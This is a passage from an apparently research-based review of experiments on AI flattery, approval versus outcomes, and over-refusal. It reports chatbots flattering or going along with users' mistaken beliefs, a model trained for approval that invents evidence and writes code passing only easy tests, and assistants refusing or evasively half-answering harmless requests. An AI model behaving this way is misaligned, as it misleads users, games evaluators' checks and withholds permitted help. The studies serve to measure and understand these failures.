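People who chose the flattering assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. So most of them don't seem to have mistaken flattery for better advice. They wanted to be understood, and they picked the assistant that seemed to understand them.

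People who chose the challenging assistant, by contrast, more often said it gave the most objective advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw no difference in objectivity between a flattering assistant and a critical one, but each had interacted with only one. Hsee's account would predict roughly this pattern. The studies used different measures, however, since Ibrahim and colleagues collected reasons for a choice and not ratings of every assistant. Seeing the alternatives may have helped some people notice the flattery, but most still chose the flattering assistant.

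This was closer to an own-use choice than a rating is, since people were picking an assistant for a problem of their own. However, Ibrahim and colleagues don't describe any consequences of the choice, so it was a stated preference. None of the three options was the ordinary model, GPT-4o, either. GPT-4o leans towards flattery by default, so the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's answers. Some people may have rejected that assistant because it sounded slightly stilted, not because it was balanced.

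An earlier part of the same study suggests that people describe their needs differently when they aren't choosing an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal situation, either with someone close to them or with an AI. People valued understanding and validation much less from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. A different group then chose the flattering assistant largely because it made them feel understood. However, the first comparison was between AI and friends or family, and people may want much less understanding from an AI than from a friend but still prefer an AI that offers some.

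The appeal of flattery also lasted longer than one conversation. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The analysis covered 1,364 people. Those with the flattering assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

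The experiment couldn't show whether participants would return to an assistant by choice, because they earned a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. About 84% of those with an assistant finished. Dropout rates did not differ detectably among the three assistants, so disliking the challenging one evidently wasn't enough to make people give up the bonus.

### Adding flattery to an ordinary assistant

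Ordinary assistants already flatter people. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The flattering assistant in their live experiment affirmed people about as often as leading commercial products, so the experiment in effect compared something like an ordinary assistant with an unusually critical one.

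Hall and Hart's experiment included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Lee reports that people found it about as likeable and enjoyable as the validating one, and put in about as much mental effort with it. Similarly, neither of Naveed and Fain's flattering versions scored detectably higher than their ordinary model for respect, satisfaction or trust, and the ordinary model had the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust.

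The instructions did make the model more flattering. In Naveed and Fain's tests with social and personal messages, the ordinary model validated the user 78% of the time, and both flattering versions did so 94% of the time. But the experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions out of a set of 30. Most involved real money. For example, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund, or they estimated someone's tax bill for a bonus. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked for a few minutes to an ordinary-style assistant, for others they talked to one with extra instructions to make them feel confident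 in their leaning, and for the rest they had no conversation. On average, 62% of the ordinary version's arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with extra instructions.

After each conversation, people rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew that this answer might count. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one such answer determined which chatbot they got. The choice was therefore real, but it had only a small chance of mattering and affected only a few minutes of conversation.

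The extra flattery lowered the average rating for usefulness by 0.07 points out of 5 and for enjoyment by 0.03 points. It also lowered the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%. All three effects are tiny, and the effect on reuse is only borderline statistically significant (p < 0.10). The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about three points to no drop. The experiment gives good evidence that people did not want more flattery, but only weak evidence that they rejected it.

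A better model mattered more to people than the amount of flattery. Half the conversations used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o, and participants did not know which they had. People who had talked to GPT-5.2 were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less flattering than the experiment's ordinary version, and all were less flattering than the version with extra instructions. The models had not become more flattering since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled near the amount of flattery users like best.

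That may be right, but participants in the experiment could not choose an assistant that was less flattering than usual, so they could not show that they would have liked one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most participants passed over both the neutral and challenging assistants, which suggests that many people would not like a less flattering assistant, at least for advice about their own lives.

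### What the advice changed

In the experiment on real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to the affirming assistant were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, at 1.5 to 2 points for how right people felt and 1 to 1.5 points for their willingness to make amends.

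Besides feelings and intentions, Cheng and colleagues looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Writing an apology is harder than marking a scale but much easier than delivering one, and the researchers did not follow the relationships afterwards.

Some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have been making a mistake. Outside readers had judged that the person was in the wrong in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they asked for ambiguous conflicts, where people might still change their minds, and for ones that weren't too serious. An assistant that disapproved of everyone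 would have pushed some people to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

Without a neutral assistant for comparison, it is also unclear whether flattery made people less willing to make amends or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral answers as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutral answers in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the findings suggest that criticism may account for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

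Three weeks of flattery had some effects that one conversation might not. People with the flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70. They also became relatively more inclined to seek advice from the AI instead of friends and family, by 0.37 points. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the social satisfaction comparison only as exploratory. Still, people in this group liked their assistant best, and their ratings of it would not have revealed that they had become less satisfied with other people.

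Conlon and Schwardmann found a more encouraging result when they compared AI advice with no advice. They tested whether conversations pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning. Without a conversation, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After people talked to the ordinary version, the gap was 0.81. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

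An assistant that mostly argues for what someone already believes can still bring that person closer to people who believe the opposite, because it also mentions facts and objections that they had missed. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and allow for it. In support of this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. They also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the conversations to push people further apart. (The questionnaire had drawn attention to sycophancy just before, which may have influenced some of them.)

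The extra flattery removed most of this benefit. After conversations with the more flattering version, choices were 1.00 standard deviations apart, not detectably different from the gap with no conversation. This version mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often, so the flattery did harm in the sense that people lost information they would otherwise have used.

More critical advice isn't always more useful, either. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant and revised their drafts. Those who used the objective version added 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary one. But when an AI graded the final emails without being told which version had been used, there was no detectable difference in quality. The emails were simple complaints about a wrong delivery and noisy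 neighbours, so there may not have been much to criticise.

### Why the results clash

The studies seem to disagree about whether people want flattery partly because they compared it with different things.

| Study | Flattery compared with | Question to participants | Result for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An assistant that disapproved | How likely are you to return? | About 13% higher |
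| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging assistant | Which of the three would you continue with? | Chosen by 54.6% |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | A challenging and an ordinary chatbot | How much did you like it, and would you use it again? | Better than the challenging one, and liked about as much as the ordinary one |
| Naveed and Fain | An objective and an ordinary version | How respectful, satisfying and trustworthy was it? | More respectful and satisfying than the objective one, and level with the ordinary one |
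| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary version | Do you want the same chatbot next time? (The answer might count) | 1.5 percentage points lower |

This difference in comparisons probably explains most of the disagreement. Hall and Hart found that people approved of a flattering chatbot more than a critical one, but no more than an ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found the same. Within each of those experiments, people discussed the same kind of topic and answered the same questions, so neither the topic nor the stakes can explain the two results. Approval seems to rise a good deal between a critical assistant and an ordinary one, which is the range Cheng and colleagues measured. It then seems to level off between an ordinary assistant and a flattering one, which is the range Conlon and Schwardmann measured.

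Incentives explain less than one might expect from the research on hypothetical bias. With extra flattery, ratings of usefulness and enjoyment went down slightly, and so did answers to the question about reuse, the only one of the three where the answer might have had consequences. If people disliked flattery but were too polite to say so, the reuse answers should have fallen more than the other two. This is a weak test, because the incentive was so small. None of the five studies attached any consequence to choosing between a flattering assistant and a critical one, where politeness or wishful thinking might matter more.

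The subject of the conversation could still affect how much flattery people want. Someone estimating a tax bill to earn a bonus loses money if the assistant encourages them instead of giving the answer, but someone who has quarrelled with a friend has no correct answer to look up and may mainly want understanding. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less interested in discussing moral decisions with an AI than other decisions, and none of the 30 decisions was about a quarrel. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much flattery people want from an assistant when they are upset. However, Hall and Hart's participants were discussing relationship problems, and they liked the validating chatbot no better than the ordinary one.

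### Approval and choice

On this evidence, people mostly choose flattery for themselves as well as approving of it. The experiments do not support the idea that raters reward flattering answers but choose candid ones for their own problems. Cheng and colleagues' participants were discussing their own conflicts when they rated the affirming assistant more highly and said they would return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had tried the alternatives, and most still wanted to keep using the flattering one.

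That majority was modest, however. After only three rounds of conversation with each assistant, about 45% of people wanted one that didn't take their side. A company that chose an assistant only by its popularity would give those people the wrong one. People's taste for flattery also has limits, since no experiment found that they preferred an assistant more flattering than the ordinary ones.

The gap these experiments show is mainly between what people like and how the advice affects them. Hall and Hart's participants felt they had learned more from the chatbot they liked less. Asking people which assistant they would choose for themselves, instead of which answer is better, would not close this gap, because they would probably still choose the flattering assistant.

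## Experiments in which people have to act on the answer

Quiz answers and computer programs are usually either right or wrong, while how well someone has handled a quarrel is hard to judge. Researchers have used quizzes and programming tasks to record both what people thought of an AI's help and how well they did with it. People's opinions of the help often don't match their results, for at least three reasons.

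The woman with the lunch-delivery plan may approve the flattering answer because she knows too little about business to notice that it leaves out the drivers' wages. She may know enough but not have time to check the figures. Or she may see the mistake and approve the answer anyway, because tonight she wants encouragement more than a correct budget. She prefers the flawed answer only in the last case. In the first two, she wants a sound plan and wrongly thinks she has one. Her thumbs-up is the same each time, so an experiment can tell the cases apart only if it also records what she wanted, what she noticed and how long she had.

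### Early tests with puzzles, summaries and code

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, tested four models older than ChatGPT. In one experiment, 350 crowdworkers each spent about half an hour on one of five crosswords and could message a model for help. People rated the same model, a large version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the most helpful on every puzzle. But its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and on another they did worse than users of other models. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident falsehoods for help. A smaller model in the experiment told one player that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

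The ratings still gave some indication of which model helped people most. Across all five puzzles, users of the top-rated model got 63% of the letters right, compared with 47% to 56% for the others. When 342 other people answered quiz questions with a model's help, those using the model rated most helpful scored highest, with 69% correct compared with 48% to 54%. Some crossword players also cared about more than finishing the grid. One said the puzzle might be less fun if the AI supplied all the answers.

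Another experiment compared users with outside readers. Thirty-nine crowdworkers corrected model-written summaries of news articles. They changed the large GPT-3 model's summaries least, by about 12 words each, compared with 16 for a smaller model's. Yet outside readers found 89% of the smaller model's summaries faithful to the article, and only 65% of the large model's. The smaller model had copied long passages word for word, which keeps a summary accurate but may leave an editor with more to rewrite. Neither group was necessarily mistaken, since the readers were checking a text and the editors needed something to work from. But choosing a model by the readers' ratings would have given the editors more work.

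*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The rest had one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how fast people worked, how often they accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and how helpful they found the model.

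People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with CodeLlama-34b, a mid-sized model, were 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b were 10 seconds slower. Yet programmers rated the mid-sized model 3.3 out of 10 and the smaller one 4.2, and they accepted 5% of the mid-sized model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. With only about 30 people per version, the differences in time saved and in acceptance could both be due to chance. No model detectably changed how many tasks people completed. The experiment gives no sign that programmers' ratings followed their speed, but it doesn't establish that they liked the more useful model less.

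Their comments suggest why. Many complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the code they had already written or were in the wrong programming language. In the chat version, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, which annoyed people even though the delay had no detectable effect on their performance.

Programmers who accept few suggestions aren't necessarily making a mistake, either, since they can rightly reject nineteen and save time with the twentieth. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. For this reason, the researchers also checked whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later. CodeLlama-34b did better than CodeLlama-7b on this measure, consistent with the time it saved.

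*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for assistants that look up documents before answering. People using the middle-sized of three models were among the most accurate, but they rated it below both the smaller and the larger one. Participants had no clear favourite, however, so this is weak evidence that they preferred worse help.

### Too little time to check

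*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. People judged answers the model gave before and after this training. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

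For the stories, they trained the model in two separate runs, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one with a reward model built from Arena votes. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

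Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
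| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' only job was to say whether the answer was correct, and they earned more when they got this right, so they had no reason to prefer a wrong answer. They also didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. Those judging stories used the full three minutes allowed both before and after, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540).

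Evaluators judging answers about the stories probably lacked time more than ability. The passages were several thousand words long, which few people can read in three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could find them. After training, the model also made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

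The programming results are harder to interpret. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, but they relied on a few simple tests, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of them. On one problem, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled and so harder to check by reading. More time might have helped, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so they couldn't tell evaluators who ran out of time from those who would never have found the error.

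Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed how the model came to be misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the training code. During training, the model saw only the opening of each story, which in nearly nine cases out of ten was too little to determine the answer. The reward model saw none of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by making its answers sound correct.

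The critics repeated the Arena version with the full stories and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy then rose above 70% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. The critics did not repeat the other two versions or have people judge the new answers. The original researchers replied that developers often shorten long texts and that real evaluators can't check everything either.

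The criticism is strong against ordinary RLHF. A developer whose model can see the relevant text should expect some of the training to make it more accurate, so the numbers in the table are a poor guide to commercial products. The programming result may hold up better, because the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. The criticism doesn't apply to the evaluators' behaviour. They were hurried, wanted to be right and lost money when they were wrong, yet they approved most of the trained model's wrong answers about stories.

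### Errors that people could not see

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, came closer to ordinary use by having people follow an AI's plans as well as judge them. They gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by an AI. People first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to follow it, with a calculator or a search engine. Because the plans were assigned at random, the researchers could see how people did with plans they had rejected.

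Comparing average scores would have been unfair to a plan that happened to go to weaker solvers. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It estimates a skill *θ* for each person and a difficulty *β* for each question when paired with a particular plan. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *γ* measures how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. A person whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The researchers modelled solving time in a similar way, so that a low *β* also meant faster correct answers. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower *β* was the more helpful.

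People preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They did about equally well with plans they had picked and plans they had rejected, so they were not picking plans that suited them personally. They tended to like short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature made a plan more helpful. Balepur and colleagues read through the 129 cases in which people had preferred the less helpful plan and concluded that people had overlooked flaws, been misled by steps that looked good on the surface, or avoided unfamiliar methods.

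Even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%, because about seven people tried each plan, which made the estimates of helpfulness rough, and some pairs of plans may have been equally good. But the researchers asked participants to judge exactly what was later measured, and many participants were competing for a bonus that rewarded speed and accuracy. Participants wanted the plan that worked but were bad at recognising it beforehand. They might have rated the plans differently after using them (a hindsight rating).

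Using an answer doesn't always expose its faults, though. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each and spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The students knew the basics of the subject but were not experts. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the mistaken beliefs in the student's question, compiled by another AI that had the solutions. One chatbot was told to go along with those beliefs. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

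Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. They followed the two chatbots' advice about equally often, but the sycophantic chatbot's advice was useless much more often.

Yet the students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy. They did rate the improvement in their program lower after using the sycophantic chatbot, but some blamed themselves for asking uninformed questions. One student spent several rounds trying to get an irrelevant piece of code to work and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

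Another student rated the correcting chatbot as unreliable because it kept saying that the program was overfitting, meaning that the program had learned the quirks of its training examples and would do badly on new ones. The chatbot was right, but the student never accepted this.

These students had little time, but lack of knowledge seems the better explanation, since most could not name the difference even when an interviewer asked later. As one of them said, someone who knows the field can easily spot wrong information. In the experiments on flattery, people tended to rate an extra-flattering assistant about as highly as an ordinary one. Bo and colleagues found that results can differ very widely even when ratings are this close.

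The difference would probably be smaller in everyday use. An ordinary chatbot doesn't get a list of the user's mistakes, so it would correct fewer of them. The instructions to agree also made the sycophantic chatbot less accurate, so the two chatbots differed in the quality of their advice as well as in whether they agreed with students or corrected them. 24 students are also too few to rule out a modest difference in the ratings. In Naveed and Fain's email study, where there was less to get wrong, more critical feedback made no detectable difference to the results.

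### Preferring speed to understanding

None of these experiments shows people recognising a serious fault in an AI's help and choosing it anyway. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited their files for them. The others had a chatbot limited to short explanations and general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

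Without looking at their code, the students then answered 12 questions about it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features to the game. For this part everyone used the restricted chatbot.

Students with the agent finished the original task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions about their code. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from more complete games. After the researchers adjusted for this head start, the students who had written their own code did better. Agent users who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

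The agent's users said that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. They had noticed this loss of understanding, at least roughly, and thought the speed was worth it, so this is a difference of preference rather than a failure to detect an error.

The students' preference may also have been sensible. They were building a small game for course credit, and nobody had told them they would have to explain or extend it. Someone responsible for a company's payment system might choose differently. The alternative was also unusually limited, since ordinary chatbots write whole programs on request. The experiment shows that people will knowingly give up understanding for speed when little depends on the result, but not that they would do so in work they had to maintain.

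People who prefer a tool for its speed can be wrong about whether it makes them faster. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that an AI coding tool had made them 20% more productive, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Balepur and colleagues note that Becker's team has since acknowledged flaws in the experiment, including selection bias, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the size of the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. Still, a developer in Becker's experiment could have preferred the tool for its speed and been wrong, whereas the students who gave that reason for preferring an agent had worked faster.

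## Refusals: annotators, voters and users compared

The woman with the lunch-delivery plan might ask an assistant how couriers usually get past the front desk of an office building. The assistant could refuse because a burglar might ask the same thing. An annotator checking answers for danger might well mark the refusal as the safer response, but the refusal would annoy the woman.

*Over-refusal* means declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely. It seems a better example than flattery of behaviour that raters approve and users reject, since most people chose flattery for themselves too. Paid annotators rewarded evasive answers in 2022, while voters on Chatbot Arena have voted heavily against refusals. But the annotators and voters were different people answering different questions.

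### How annotators came to reward evasion

Bai and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two separate jobs that crowdworkers did when Anthropic collected its early training data. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, known as red teaming, they tried to get the assistant to misbehave, for instance to help plan a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the *more harmful* of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. In these red-teaming comparisons, the researchers treated the answer the worker had not picked as the better one.

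A reply like "I can't answer that" does well under this rule because it contains nothing harmful, so almost any real answer will look at least as harmful. The workers had no way to record that a refusal was rude or useless, or that the request had been harmless. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, the data contained few examples of an assistant dealing well with a bad request over several turns.

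Some early versions of the assistants that Bai and colleagues trained recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness, which is easier to learn than helpfulness because a model only has to recognise harmful requests and decline them. The two goals also conflicted in their reward models, where those trained mainly on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other.

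Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, says the assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. Once it met an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. For the new project's comparisons, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful harmless answer to an evasive one. The assistant trained for harmlessness then lost much of its earlier lead on harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful, and the researchers suspected the new instruction was the reason. If they were right, the crowdworkers did what Anthropic asked both times and had no special liking for evasion.

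The red-teaming workers also had no use for the answers. Someone who asked about a bank robbery wasn't planning one, so they lost nothing from a refusal.

### How Arena voters treat refusals

Many Arena voters, by contrast, presumably want an answer to what they ask. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses 49,938 comparisons in which a visitor sent one message and voted on two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted all the answers in the data. The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite limitations such as a lack of live data. It matched the hand labels for 88% of the answers Pasch held back for testing.

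Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Some of the refusals' wins came when the other model had also refused or hedged. Against an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time. The penalty did not shrink when Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and how long their answers were.

Voters were much more tolerant of answers that voiced an ethical concern and then tried to help anyway than of outright refusals. Such answers won 27% of the time against ordinary ones. Among outright refusals, longer ones and those that stuck more closely to the subject of the request did better. This may mean voters appreciate an explanation or an alternative, though length is a crude measure of either.

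Pasch also ran OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags violent, hateful, sexual or illegal content, on the requests that had drawn ethical refusals. It left 70% of them unflagged. Many of these were jokes, or questions about things like cheating in video games. Voters did make some allowance for danger:

| Request that drew an ethical refusal | Refusal won | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 7% | 55% |
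| Flagged for any reason | 11% | 43% |
| Flagged as seeking help with something illegal | 15% | 34% |

Even for requests that involved something illegal, though, voters rejected the refusal more than twice as often as they picked it.

The voting site probably makes refusals look worse than they would elsewhere. A voter usually sees the refusal next to another model's answer, which shows that the request could be answered. Someone using a single assistant has no such comparison and may assume that any assistant would have refused. Hsee's dictionary buyers likewise weighed a fault differently depending on what else they could see.

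Visitors to the site also decide what to ask, and the prospect of a refusal can affect whether they send a risky request. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, therefore model this decision along with the vote. People who don't ask because they expect a refusal leave no vote. Others may send provocative requests mainly to see which model gives in, and they will vote for the one that does.

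### AI judges are more forgiving

In a companion analysis, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two AI models judge the same Arena comparisons. Each judge saw the request and both answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them, and chose a winner or called a tie.

| Type of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% won, 33% lost | 46% won, 44% lost | 50% won, 47% lost |
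| Technical refusal | 16% won, 46% lost | 27% won, 59% lost | 24% won, 66% lost |
| Ethical refusal | 8% won, 51% lost | 31% won, 50% lost | 27% won, 58% lost |

The win rates alone exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges called far fewer ties and so gave nearly every kind of answer more wins. Comparing wins with losses is fairer. Human voters rejected ethical refusals about six times as often as they picked them. The ratio was about two to one for Llama and 1.6 to one for GPT-4o. On technical refusals, the human and AI verdicts were much closer. So the AI judges were lenient specifically toward refusals that gave a moral reason, not toward unhelpful answers in general.

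Pasch's explanation is that companies had trained both judges to refuse harmful requests, so the judges favoured answers like those they would have written. This is plausible, but Pasch did not examine how the judges' training affected their verdicts. Neither judge preferred ethical refusals to the alternatives, so a developer who replaced human voters with one of these models would weaken the pressure against moralising refusals but not reverse it.

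### Five ways to answer an awkward question

Arena votes show that people dislike refusals, but not which kinds they dislike least. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 480 people in the United States. Each participant put two ready-made questions to each of four chatbots. Every question came with a motive to imagine. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might imagine being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or wanting material to offend a particular group.

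GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance. One answered fully, and the other four withheld something in different ways. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with innocent motives and held back on those with harmful ones. For the rest, they did the opposite. After each reply, participants rated it on several seven-point scales. The table shows how many points lower each kind of reply scored than a full answer.

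| Reply | What it does | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | 3.45 | 2.98 | 2.36 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.68 | 2.19 | 1.45 |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information | 2.74 | 2.25 | 1.71 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and doesn't mention leaving anything out | 1.41 | 1.21 | 0.62 |

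Partial compliance reduced goodwill less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The motive people imagined having for the request made almost no difference. Even when they rated how ethically appropriate a reply was, the kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation and the motive for less than 0.1%. People who imagined wanting jokes to insult others still preferred the chatbot to provide them.

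That may reflect the experiment's design more than people's ethics. Participants only had to imagine the harm, and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that sounded harmless, such as how vaccines work or why a balanced diet is good for you. Answering these fully poses little danger whatever the user's motive, so the experiment mostly measured how people react to over-refusal.

Partial compliance may also have succeeded because many participants missed what it left out. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no sign that the chatbot is refusing. When participants rated how far each reply had complied with the request, they put partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a direct refusal. They never had to use the information. The woman with the lunch plan might rate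 a pleasant paragraph about the importance of building security quite highly and discover only at the front desk that it hadn't told her what to do, whereas an open refusal would at least have sent her to look elsewhere.

People can prefer a bad answer to a refusal even when they suspect that it is bad. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 replies to factual questions. Some replies were correct, some contained invented information and, for most participants, some were refusals in which the AI said it was unable to answer. People rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were more satisfied with the invented answers than with the refusals.

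People were more satisfied when the AI gave a reason for refusing, but only if refusals were rare. When an AI sometimes said it could not answer, people rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. None of these refusals were on ethical grounds, and participants did not need the answers they were evaluating. Someone choosing a medicine dose might feel differently about getting a false answer instead of none.

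### What reward models made of the same replies

Zheng and colleagues then gave the five kinds of reply to five widely used reward models and to GPT-4o, instructed to act as a judge. They used one set of questions that sounded harmless and another that sounded harmful but could be innocent in context. They tested every question with no motive, an innocent motive and a malicious motive.

The models often ranked partial compliance last among the four ways of holding back, although participants liked it most. When the motive was malicious, several models gave their top score to a direct refusal, which participants had liked least. The models' rankings also differed. Two models ranked a full answer first on the harmful-sounding questions, whatever the motive.

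Some of this conflict with users is easy to defend. The models received the malicious motive in writing, and refusing someone who has announced a plan to commit fraud is sensible. A low score for a vague answer may also be right, because vagueness is a fault. Ranking a bare refusal above an explained one is harder to defend. Both withhold the same information, and participants found the explained refusal less frustrating and more ethically appropriate. Training an assistant on such scores could make it more curt without making it safer.

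Nine assistants that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom used partial compliance, as one might expect if models like these had helped to train them. More recent assistants rarely use it either. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. Partial compliance here meant delivering a recognisable part of what the user had asked for, which is more than the vague replies in Zheng and colleagues' study did. When they refused, most models mainly gave ethical reasons, the kind that did worst with Arena voters, but they often provided or offered a safer alternative. Refusing was usually the right response to these requests, so the results show how recent models refuse but not how often they refuse needlessly.

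### Do people leave after a refusal?

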